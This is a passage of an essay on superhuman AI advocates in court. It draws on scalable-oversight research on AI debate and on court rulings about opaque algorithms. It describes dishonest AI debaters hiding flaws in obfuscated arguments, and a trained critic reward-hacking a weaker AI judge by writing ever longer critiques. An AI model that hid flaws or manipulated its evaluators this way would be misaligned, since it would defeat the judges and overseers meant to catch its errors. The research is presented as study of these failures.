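But the advocate has to know where to attack. Take a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges and assert that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent knows that at least one assertion is false but cannot tell which. Whichever range the opponent picks, the dishonest debater splits it into ten more and makes the same claim about each. This is an obfuscated argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments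 with debate.

Ostrey's advocate attacked about 300 of the 4,200 steps. If exactly one step was wrong and the advocate could do no better than choose steps at random, it had about a 7% chance of attacking it. The advocate might have been sure that the conclusion was false and still have run out of objections. The judge's rule would then have rewarded Marsh's advocate for hiding the flaw well.

### Giving odds instead of naming the flaw

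Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, lets the challenger win without finding the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The challenger, called the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true. The prover must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. The two debate that smaller claim in the same way, and so on until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. The prover gains only if it names the direction of the error correctly, and its gain is proportional to the size of the error.

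Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point, so the prover gains very little. Ostrey's advocate could say that it did not know which of the 4,200 steps was wrong but thought that one of them was. Marsh's advocate would then have to show that this was unreasonable, and answering three hundred objections would not be enough.

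An honest prover can also lose under this method, since the estimator can cast a little doubt on everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that the honest prover wins only if it can answer the smaller claims and its argument is stable, meaning that a small chance of error in each part leads to only a modestly larger chance of error in the conclusion. A long chain is not stable. If each of Marsh's 4,200 steps has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion's chance of failing could be as high as 42%. The method rejects fragile arguments even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

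A newer version makes it easier to see why. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debater who claims that most of the research papers on a question support her view. If she says that 66 out of 99 do, and in truth there is no majority, at least 17 of those 66 must be false examples. Her opponent has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance by checking ten. If she says that 50 out of 99 support her, a single false example could make her claim false, and her opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the paper's rules, the opponent can win by showing that her argument depends this much on single items.

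Their method gives a guarantee for each question, rather than on average as the earlier one did. This matters to Ostrey because it has only one case. They also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment simply as a source of answers and assumes nothing about how people reach them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence to be stable, and they are probably right about some of them. Marsh's comparison of several thousand tenants could still hold despite a few bad medical records. But a claimant also has to establish every element of her claim, and the argument that leads from a particle to a scar may fail at any step. That is another reason to demand supporting evidence, as Belgian law does for anonymous witnesses. These methods also assume that everyone agrees on how the smaller claims add up, so a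 court that used them would have to fix this in advance. They assume too that a human will answer the simplest questions correctly.

### How judges have done in recent tests

Those guarantees are mathematical, and experiments with actual judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest gains for human judges in recent work. The researchers wrote a hundred pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people judged the debates, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

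| Judge | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, after hearing a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped people. Advice from a single AI system, which argued for the true statement half the time, made them more confident but no more accurate. However, the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only one of the five experiments, and the percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. The margin of error for a group that small is about ten points, so their final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing.

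If a judge in an evenly matched contest were right 57.6% of the time, a win would raise the chance that Marsh is right from 20% to about 25%. Confident judges did better, with three-quarters of judgments correct when confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. A court that decided only when its judge was that confident would still get a quarter of those decisions wrong, and it would need another way to settle most of its cases.

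Voting helped more than discussion. People who discussed the question after the debate were right about as often after the discussion as before it (62% and 63%). Carro and colleagues call their results for groups preliminary.

Of the eight AI models that judged without being told what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved by more than chance could easily explain. Most of them started out far more accurate than the human judges, presumably because they had seen the facts in training. They had little to learn from the debate and could still be talked out of a right answer. Panels of identical AI judges did not fix this. When the researchers gave some copies of a model a false starting belief and required the panel to agree, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models did better.

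In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI systems judge answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree with each answer. They scored the judges on recognising both right and wrong answers. The critic raised the score by between 7 and 16 points in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no real difference in the other two.

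In the pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. In the others, the judge summarised the critic's disagreement instead of checking it. One judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, yet it gained 14 points with the critic. It did not need to solve a puzzle to see that a proposed solution failed on an example the critic pointed out.

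Marsh's judge was in the worse position because she could not check the objections. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of reply brought no measurable improvement over a single critique. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but their result does not support deciding for whichever side kept answering longest.

### What training does to advocates

The debaters in both studies were general-purpose systems that had not practised on these judges. A law firm's AI advocate might have practised extensively, and its developers might have used its wins and losses to train it.

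Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training at Google DeepMind on maths problems with checkable answers. A weaker AI judge rewarded an AI system whenever the judge thought the system's solution was correct. The system soon learned to write solutions the judge would accept, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then had the same system also play a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it, and held up through much more training. A system trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

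That is good news for debate, but it depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Kenton and colleagues think that manipulating the judge is "probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. They prevented it by penalising critiques longer than a set limit, which could be as high as 150 words, though this left the critic less room to explain itself. A weaker judge was easier to manipulate, but letting the other side reply made up for that.

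The judge in the early runs at Google DeepMind was a machine, and a human judge would have different weaknesses. But long, dense answers also persuaded people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A company that trained its advocates on which arguments win before judges who can't check them would be repeating those early runs with human judges. Courts already limit the length of written submissions, and a strict limit might be one of the more useful protections for someone in Ostrey's position. But it could also stop an honest advocate from making a sound case that needs 4,200 steps.

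### Checking without understanding

For some claims, a judge can test an advocate instead of choosing between speakers. Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look identical to her, and an advocate says that they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the advocate could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so twenty correct answers would make her confident that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

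Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out what a person needs to do something similar with an AI system. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the system answers. For example, an organiser checking a conference schedule for clashes can list every requirement and test a random sample against the room bookings. Asking the AI system to explain the schedule may help the organiser decide where to look, but it adds no evidence. By this standard, the untested contest in Marsh's trial was not evidence.

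Repeated checks can also make up for the person's own mistakes. Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time. A false claim then has less than a 1% chance of passing seven checks in a row. If the person carries out one check in ten wrongly, and each mistake might let a false claim pass, she needs eight checks to stay below 1%. But her mistakes can also make a true claim fail. If they always did, and one failure was enough for rejection, she would accept a true claim only 43% of the time. Adding checks therefore protects Ostrey from a false claim but makes it more likely that Marsh loses with a true one.

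The proof assistants that mathematicians use remove most of this human error, because a program checks the proof. OpenAI released proofs checked this way in October 2026. Such programs guard against mistakes that experts miss. For example, the first preprint on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, and new co-authors later found and fixed it.

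A proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In mathematics a few experts can usually read the statement and agree on its meaning, even when the proof is beyond them. In law the parties often dispute the statement itself. "Ostrey failed to take reasonable care" has no formal definition, and a lawyer who wrote one would be deciding much of the case. Zhang and colleagues' method covers only statements that are definitely true or false, which many legal conclusions are not.

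Marsh's claim about causation is either true or false, but to check it the judge would need a test with a known chance of failing a harmless coating, and nobody has one. A proof assistant could not supply one, because it cannot check premises about the world.

Parts of a case can still be put in a form that can be checked. A program can confirm the arithmetic behind the damages, or whether a claimant sued before the deadline. A court could also compare a random hundred of the tenants' medical records with the hospitals' own files. If 5% of the records were false, the chance that all hundred would match is about 0.6%. The judge could therefore learn something solid about the data without knowing any immunology. As with the 99 research papers, though, random checks help most when the argument would still hold despite the few errors they miss.

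### How closely these tasks resemble a trial

Debate experiments resemble trials in that the researchers assign each debater a side, as clients do with advocates. Giving both sides copies of the same model keeps the contest even, whereas the advocates in a real trial may be unevenly matched.

The tasks are much smaller in most other ways. Carro and colleagues' judges read at most about 600 words of argument, on questions that were hard because the facts were unfamiliar. Any of the judges could have looked up the answer if the rules had allowed it, and none had to judge a long argument that no human expert could follow. The statements were also the researchers' own, and no specialist had verified them.

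A real judge has advantages that these volunteers lacked. She can spend weeks on the case, question both advocates, appoint an expert and order a laboratory test. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution. She also doesn't have to treat the two answers equally, because the burden of proof lets her find against a claimant who leaves her unsure. Courtroom advocates also argue in speech, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and they note that people may be more or less persuasive face to face.

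Trials also have disadvantages that the experiments left out. The volunteers in the experiments had no stake in the result, while a judge may hear the same advocates repeatedly, which gives developers a chance to learn what persuades her. Parties also usually settle clear cases, so the ones that reach a judge are likely to be harder than the average dispute.

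## When only one party has a superhuman advocate

Ostrey lost to Marsh even though it had an AI advocate of its own. If it had relied on human lawyers instead, they could have found mistakes only in the steps of Marsh's argument that human specialists can follow. The judge could have learned nothing from their silence about the other steps, because they would have been silent whether or not those steps were sound.

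An adversarial trial relies on each party to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge doesn't have to find them all. If only one party can do this, its own mistakes go unnoticed, and the verdict may depend on which side is stronger, as it did when the abbot's champions scared off the villagers' champions at Rosny.

### Equality of arms

European human rights law has a fair-trial rule for unequal contests, called equality of arms. The European Court of Human Rights explained how it applies to private lawsuits in *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993). Dombo, a Dutch company, said its bank had orally agreed at a meeting to lend it another 1.6 million guilders. Only Dombo's managing director and the bank's branch manager had been there. Dutch law then barred parties from testifying in their own cases, and the Dutch judges treated the director as the company itself. They heard the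 branch manager but not him, and Dombo lost.

The European Court held, by five votes to four, that this was unfair. It said each side must have "a reasonable opportunity to present his case", including evidence, without being put at a substantial disadvantage. The court refused to compensate Dombo for losing the lawsuit, because it could not say that the director's evidence would have changed the result. A party can therefore show that a trial was unequal even if, like Ostrey, it cannot show that the verdict was wrong.

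Judge Martens, who dissented, worried that the words "substantial disadvantage" might suggest that both sides must have equal chances of success. He thought the rule required only an equal opportunity to present arguments and evidence. If he was right, Ostrey's human lawyers could not complain as long as the judge gave them the same hearing as Marsh's advocate.

The European Court went further in *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005). McDonald's had sued Helen Steel, a part-time bar worker, and David Morris, an unemployed single father, over a leaflet that accused it of starving poor countries and selling unhealthy food. Legal aid did not cover libel, so they mostly defended themselves. The trial lasted 313 court days, then a record in England, with 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. McDonald's had a team of specialist lawyers, and the British government cited an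 estimate that the company had spent over £10 million. Steel and Morris had about £40,000 in donations and occasional help from volunteer lawyers.

To make up for this, the trial judge rephrased the defendants' questions to witnesses, and the Court of Appeal did its own legal research. The European Court still found the trial unfair. It said that neither the volunteers nor the judges were a substitute for an experienced lawyer who worked on the case throughout, and that a gap this large must have caused unfairness "despite the best efforts of the judges".

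Governments do not have to pay for total equality, though. Whether they must provide legal aid depends on what is at stake, how complex the case is, and how well the party can represent himself. The court contrasted Steel and Morris with John McVicar, who had not needed legal aid. He was an experienced journalist who had to prove one main allegation in a two-week libel trial, and he had a specialist solicitor for part of the case.

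### A psychiatrist for Glen Ake

American law has a similar rule for poor defendants who need an expert. Oklahoma charged Glen Ake with murdering a couple in 1979, and his only defence was insanity. State psychiatrists had assessed whether he was fit for trial, but nobody had assessed his state of mind at the time of the killings. The trial judge refused to provide a psychiatrist to do this, and the jury convicted him and sentenced him to death.

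In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must give poor defendants the "basic tools" of a defence, though not everything a richer defendant could buy, and ordered a new trial. Courts decide what counts as a basic tool by weighing the defendant's interest, the state's interest, and how much the help would reduce the risk of error. Ake was entitled to one competent psychiatrist, but not one of his own choice.

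Justice Rehnquist, who dissented, would have given such defendants only an independent evaluation, "not ... a defense consultant". The majority wanted the psychiatrist to help prepare the defence and the cross-examination of the state's experts. The American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Duty to Provide Psychiatric Assistance to Capital Defendants* reports that the Court confirmed the majority's view by five votes to four in *McWilliams v. Dunn* (2017). With AI, courts would likewise have to decide whether a weaker party needs a neutral expert or an ally.

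### Whether a gap in reasoning power counts

In most cases where Strasbourg has found a breach, a court or a rule had kept something from one side. Examples in legalblog.ie's *Equality of Arms [ECHR]* include an appeal that one party never received and a time limit that stopped running for only one party. Nobody had kept anything like this from Ostrey's human lawyers, who could not reason as well as Marsh's advocate. Courts have never found a breach because one side hired a cleverer barrister.

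But an ordinary lawyer can usually understand a brilliant one's argument and often find its weak point, especially with an expert's help. If Ostrey's lawyers could do neither, they were worse off than Steel and Morris, who proved that several statements in the leaflet were true. It would be odd for the rule to protect a party that could win some points but not a party that couldn't contest any.

The court also contributes to the disadvantage by admitting the argument. In *Dombo*, the unfairness came from the Dutch judges' decision about whose evidence to hear. Marsh's judge likewise chose to rely on an argument that, in this version of the case, only one side could examine. A sensible test would be whether the other party had a realistic chance of finding a serious mistake in the argument if there was one. Human lawyers would have that chance in most lawsuits, even against a very good AI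 system, but not in Marsh's.

If prosecutors use such an advocate against Ostrey's chief engineer, *Ake* gives her a stronger claim to one of her own than the company has. The Supreme Court said that a state, unlike a private litigant, has no legitimate interest in an advantage that makes the verdict less accurate. It also relied on the fact that more than 40 states already provided psychiatrists in some cases. What counts as a basic tool of defense can therefore change as practice changes, and AI advocates could become one. Chief Justice Burger thought the ruling applied only to capital cases, so the engineer could not be sure of winning.

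### What AI advocates can do in court now

The American lawyer Adam Unikowsky tested an AI advocate on *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued in the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Automating oral argument*, he describes giving the briefs and main precedents to Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Opus, a model now more than a year old. He asked it the questions that the justices had asked him, then used a synthetic voice to add its answers to the court's recording. He thought the result was outstanding. Claude's answers were direct, showed thorough knowledge of the record, and included some clever arguments that he had not thought of, though it misunderstood a few questions.

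He was the only judge of the experiment, and he left out a couple of questions that did not fit Claude's answers. The justices were responding to him, so Claude never faced a follow-up to something it had said. Human lawyers had already written the briefs, which most lawyers think matter more than the hearing.

Unikowsky also asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his clients' argument about civil rights claims. The amendment has nothing to do with the case, and Claude was reluctant to answer, but when he insisted it gave three fluent reasons. Unikowsky takes this as evidence of how quickly Claude thinks. It might worry a judge, because an advocate that can make an irrelevant provision sound helpful can probably do the same for a weak claim.

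Lawyers could follow every answer Claude gave, so its argument was not superhuman in the sense that matters for Marsh. But it shows that someone without a lawyer could already have a capable speaker at a hearing, if courts allowed it. In March 2025, a man representing himself before a New York appeal court tried to present his argument through an AI avatar without asking first, and the judges were displeased. Unikowsky suggests that courts start with a pilot scheme that lets only people without lawyers use AI in oral argument.

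### Whether cheap AI narrows the gap

Unikowsky expects AI to make trials more equal. If one side's lawyer would score 7 out of 10 and the other's 4, and AI raises both to 8, judges will be less distracted by differences in skill. Linna and Linna likewise think AI models alone are unlikely to give any law firm an advantage, because all firms can use the same leading ones. But they say large firms may benefit from private collections of past cases, especially in arbitration, where the records are not public. They also say AI could make legal aid much cheaper. In one example, a system for responding to complaints cut a junior lawyer's work from 16 hours to a few minutes. A company facing thousands of lawsuits could benefit from the same saving.

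Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people without lawyers filed 16.8% of U.S. federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases, after many years at about 11%. The rise was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was essentially no rise in patent and securities fraud cases. A detector flagged AI-written text in 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

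AI may not have caused the rise in self-represented filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the data cannot show that it did, and Shah and Levy themselves say they do not identify a causal effect. Another critic, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, notes that these filings also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. The recent rise is much larger, however. Cohen-Sasson (2026) reports in *The New Pro Se* that average quarterly filings by self-represented plaintiffs were about 55% higher after ChatGPT's release than before it.

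People who use AI to draft complaints do not seem to win more often. *The New Pro Se* compares complaints whose style suggested AI drafting with others filed in the same period. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Among the few cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of those with AI-style complaints and 8.4% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Law & Inequality's *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, a first-hand account of work at a Minneapolis firm that represents defendants, describes filings that looked "increasingly professional while remaining legally unsound".

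AI may encourage people to bring weak cases that no lawyer would take, so these figures do not show that it harms plaintiffs. Courts waived the filing fee in 27.3% of the AI-style cases and 24.4% of the others, which is not a clear enough difference to show that AI mainly helps the poor. So far, cheap AI seems to have narrowed the gap in who can write a complaint, but there is little sign that it has done the same for who wins.

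In a simple debt dispute, a cheap but competent advocate may be enough for each side. In a case like Marsh's, the result depends on which advocate is better at finding and answering objections, so a small difference in skill might decide it. The richer side could widen that difference by training its advocate on private data or paying for more computing time.

### What the remedies cost

A court could require both sides to use the same AI system, but they would still need equal budgets. Suppose another tenant sues, and Ostrey's advocate offers a 4,200-step defence with one false step. At $50 a step, a thorough check of the whole defence would cost $210,000. A tenant with $5,000 could check 100 steps and would have about a 2% chance of finding the false one. Ostrey could check every step. Ostrey would also still hold the factory records, so the court would have to make it share them.

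Equal budgets mean either that the public pays for the tenant or that the court limits what Ostrey may spend. Britain objected to public funding in *Steel and Morris*, arguing that taxpayers should not have to bring the defendants up to McDonald's level. A spending limit interferes with a party's choice of advocate, which American courts are reluctant to do. Using one system for both sides increases the risk that both advocates will miss the same mistake.

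A neutral AI assistant for the court would cost less, since the public would pay for only one system. But it would have the same limits as the neutral expert Rehnquist favored in *Ake*. It could report what it finds, but it would not look for whatever might help one side or advise that side on whether to settle. In *Steel and Morris*, even judges who made a special effort to help could not replace a lawyer. The assistant might also become the real judge, as Bazelon feared scientific advisers would.

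Limits on length would help the weaker side more, because it has less capacity to read and reply. They also cost little, and the European Court accepts simpler procedure as an alternative to legal aid. In the persuasion experiments, holding AI systems to roughly human length and speed removed their advantage over coached debaters. But a page limit doesn't restrict how much an advocate prepares. A rich party could have its system draft 10,000 versions of a 50-page argument and submit the one that best persuaded a simulated judge.

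Equal time limits would not give both sides an equal chance. If an AI system can write 4,200 steps of argument overnight, human lawyers would need months to reply, and Marsh, who is ill, would have to wait.

Courts could also make each side disclose which system it used, how much computing it paid for, and whether anyone had trained the system on the judge's past decisions. This would be hard to enforce because, as Unikowsky notes, a judge in a video hearing cannot tell whether a lawyer is reading an AI's answers from a screen. Disclosure would also reveal some of a party's strategy.

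Disclosing which system each side used would not help the weaker side find mistakes, but it could help the judge decide how much weight to give a win. A win is weaker evidence that the winner is right when the winner's system also wins many bad cases, and a judge who did not know which system each side had would treat every win alike.

A stricter rule would make each side reveal the mistakes that its own system had found in its argument. Prosecutors in Europe already have to disclose important evidence that helps the accused. A similar rule in civil cases would make the stronger side do some of the checking that the weaker side can't. The main drawback is that a party could avoid disclosure by never asking its system to look for mistakes.

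### Equal advocates, and an argument still beyond the judge

All these remedies address the complaint that one side could not fight back. In the original Marsh case, Ostrey could fight back, and its capable advocate raised three hundred objections, but the judge still could not follow the argument. In *Ake*, the psychiatrist's job was to help the defendant and also to explain a diagnosis in language that jurors could use. An AI advocate for Ostrey could do both only if the decisive points had a faithful explanation that the judge could understand.

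The same was true in *Steel and Morris*. The English courts thought some of the scientific issues too complicated for a jury, so a judge sat alone. He and the Court of Appeal wrote judgments totalling more than 1,100 pages. Better lawyers for the defendants would have given those judges better arguments to assess, whereas better advocates for both of Marsh's litigants would have given her judge more material that she could not assess.

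Equality between the advocates also would not show that Marsh's verdict was likely to be right. Two equally strong advocates can both miss a well-hidden flaw, and an easily impressed judge may favour the wrong one. In the experments with evenly matched AI debaters, people judging alone were right only a little more than half the time. Under the modest version of the burden-of-persuasion rule, Marsh would still need evidence of how often the right side wins such contests.

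## Opaque algorithms in court and the right to contest them

Ostrey could read all 4,200 steps that beat it. But people have lost jobs, phone contracts or their liberty in cases where a computer's output counted against them and nobody present could examine how the computer had reached it. Since 2016, courts in the United States and Europe have ruled on several such cases. They have mostly tried to protect contestability, a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed.

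### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely people are to reoffend, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report prepared for his sentencing included these scores, with a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge still mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

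Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept its method secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program weighed the facts about him. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument, noting that he had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 answers it listed about his record, such as his twelve earlier arrests, and argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

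Loomis could contest the program's inputs and the resulting scores, but not how it calculated them. If the program had given arrests twice the weight it should have, he could have confirmed that all 21 answers were correct without discovering the mistake. The two sides could not agree on how the program used his sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, and the state said it compared him with other men. The court held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, without deciding which side was right.

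Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, over the objection of Abrahamson, who wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also warn the judge that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it overrates the risk from minority offenders. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" the scores but not "rely" on them.

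This distinction is hard to apply. There is no reason to show the scores to the judge unless they sometimes change a sentence, and when they do, they help decide how a court punishes someone, although nobody can examine them. Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without them, but people are not very good at knowing what they would have done without a number that agreed with them. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* lists the questions Loomis put to the U.S. Supreme Court, including whether the secrecy violated his right to due process. The Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

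### Teachers who could not check their scores

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated these scores with a program that it kept secret even from the district. The district used the scores to define which teachers were ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of those teachers. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014 (Education Week, 2017).

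In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' main claim to go to trial. Under the applicable law, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error. Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers dismissed after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not get their own test. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director.

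The Houston teachers were in a similar position. Their expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the program than any teacher would get. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them. To change one teacher's score, it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's scores. Because the scores depended on one another, a teacher also could not verify her own without the data behind all the others.

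The district replied that the Constitution did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed but said the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." The parties settled before trial. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

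The teachers lost on another claim, that the scores were a bad measure of teaching. Smith treated this as a separate matter from whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. To defeat the claim, the district needed only a rational basis for its policy, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The ruling therefore gave teachers a way to challenge the calculation but very little chance to challenge the method, which is what Ostrey mainly doubts.

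### Fraud reports in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to pick out people worth investigating for benefit or tax fraud. It combined records from tax, benefits, immigration and local authorities. An earlier project had compared welfare claimants' water use with what the authorities knew of their living arrangements. The government used SyRI only in what it considered problem neighbourhoods. It did not publish the risk indicators, and it told people that the system had produced a report on them only if they asked.

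In 2020, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* declared the law behind the SyRI fraud-detection system invalid because it violated the right to private life. The government had explained that the model gave points for each risk indicator and flagged anyone whose total passed a threshold, and said that inspectors had validated it. The judges could not examine the validation, and they found it hard to understand how anyone could defend themselves against a report. They also could not tell whether the system was linking fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. They considered the human check of the results insufficient because the authorities did not publish how they made the final selection either.

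The Dutch and Wisconsin judges had about equally little knowledge of how the systems before them worked, but they reached opposite conclusions. The Wisconsin court allowed the use of its system, with warnings. The Dutch court held that a government must justify interfering with private life, and that it could not do so with a model nobody could verify. The Dutch ruling was stricter even though SyRI could only trigger an investigation, while Loomis was facing prison. The Dutch court accepted that other safeguards might have made up for the secrecy, much as the Strasbourg court accepts that safeguards can make up for a jury not giving reasons.

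### The right to an explanation in European data law

The European Union's data-protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Where it permits them, the person can usually demand human review of the decision and contest it. Companies that sell credit scores could try to avoid these rules by saying that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled out this argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which concerned a German credit agency and a refused loan. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under this ruling a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

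The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of her automated credit assessment. The scoring company told her only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

The EU judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her, because people cannot contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Vredenburgh had argued that such a right is owed morally, and the ruling confirms that EU law contains a version of it. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise or intelligible. The company must explain even a complex system. It might be enough to tell CK how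 the result would have changed if facts about her had been different. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to a court or the data-protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

By this standard, printing all 4,200 steps of Marsh's argument would not count as explaining it. The judges seem to have assumed that every such system has a short, accurate explanation, as a credit score probably does. They did not say what should happen when a system has none. If complexity is never an excuse, a company presumably should not use a system it cannot explain. Applied to trials, that would be close to the strict rule that an argument counts for nothing if the tribunal can neither follow nor test it.

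A concise explanation can also be hard to check. The expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK could verify what the company told her only if she had the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same method over a year. If the company told her only that a longer time at her address would have raised her score, she would understand the explanation but could not tell whether it was true. A judge who sees the secret material can check the explanation for her, if the judge or an expert can understand that material.

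### Data that the defence never saw

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a criminal case of this kind in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). After the failed coup of 2016, Turkish courts convicted Yalçınkaya, a teacher, and many others of belonging to a terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence against him was intelligence data indicating that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The courts held that only members of the organisation used it.

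The Grand Chamber found the trial unfair. Yalçınkaya had never received the raw data about him, and the Turkish courts had not explained why. Nor had they responded to his request for an independent examination or his doubts about the data's reliability. The Grand Chamber did not object to electronic evidence as such, and it accepted that there can be good reasons to withhold some of it, as long as the defence gets enough in return to have a genuine chance of challenging the evidence. It also found that the Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of the crime, without properly establishing what Yalçınkaya knew and intended.

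Yalçınkaya complained that he could not test whether he had used the app and that the courts inferred too much from its use. Access to the data would have helped with the first complaint, but for the second he needed judges willing to consider that someone might have used the app for another reason.

### New rules on explanations and machine evidence

Data-protection law mainly covers decisions that a computer in effect makes alone, while Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a computer's help. It applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that help a judicial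 authority interpret facts and law.

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to the kind of system courts might use. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use until the postponed rules take effect.

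Even then, it would not help Ostrey much. Marsh's advocate worked for Marsh, not the court, so Article 86 probably would not cover it. The judge has also already explained its role, which was decisive. If she had privately asked another AI system to interpret the argument, Ostrey would have a much better claim to an explanation.

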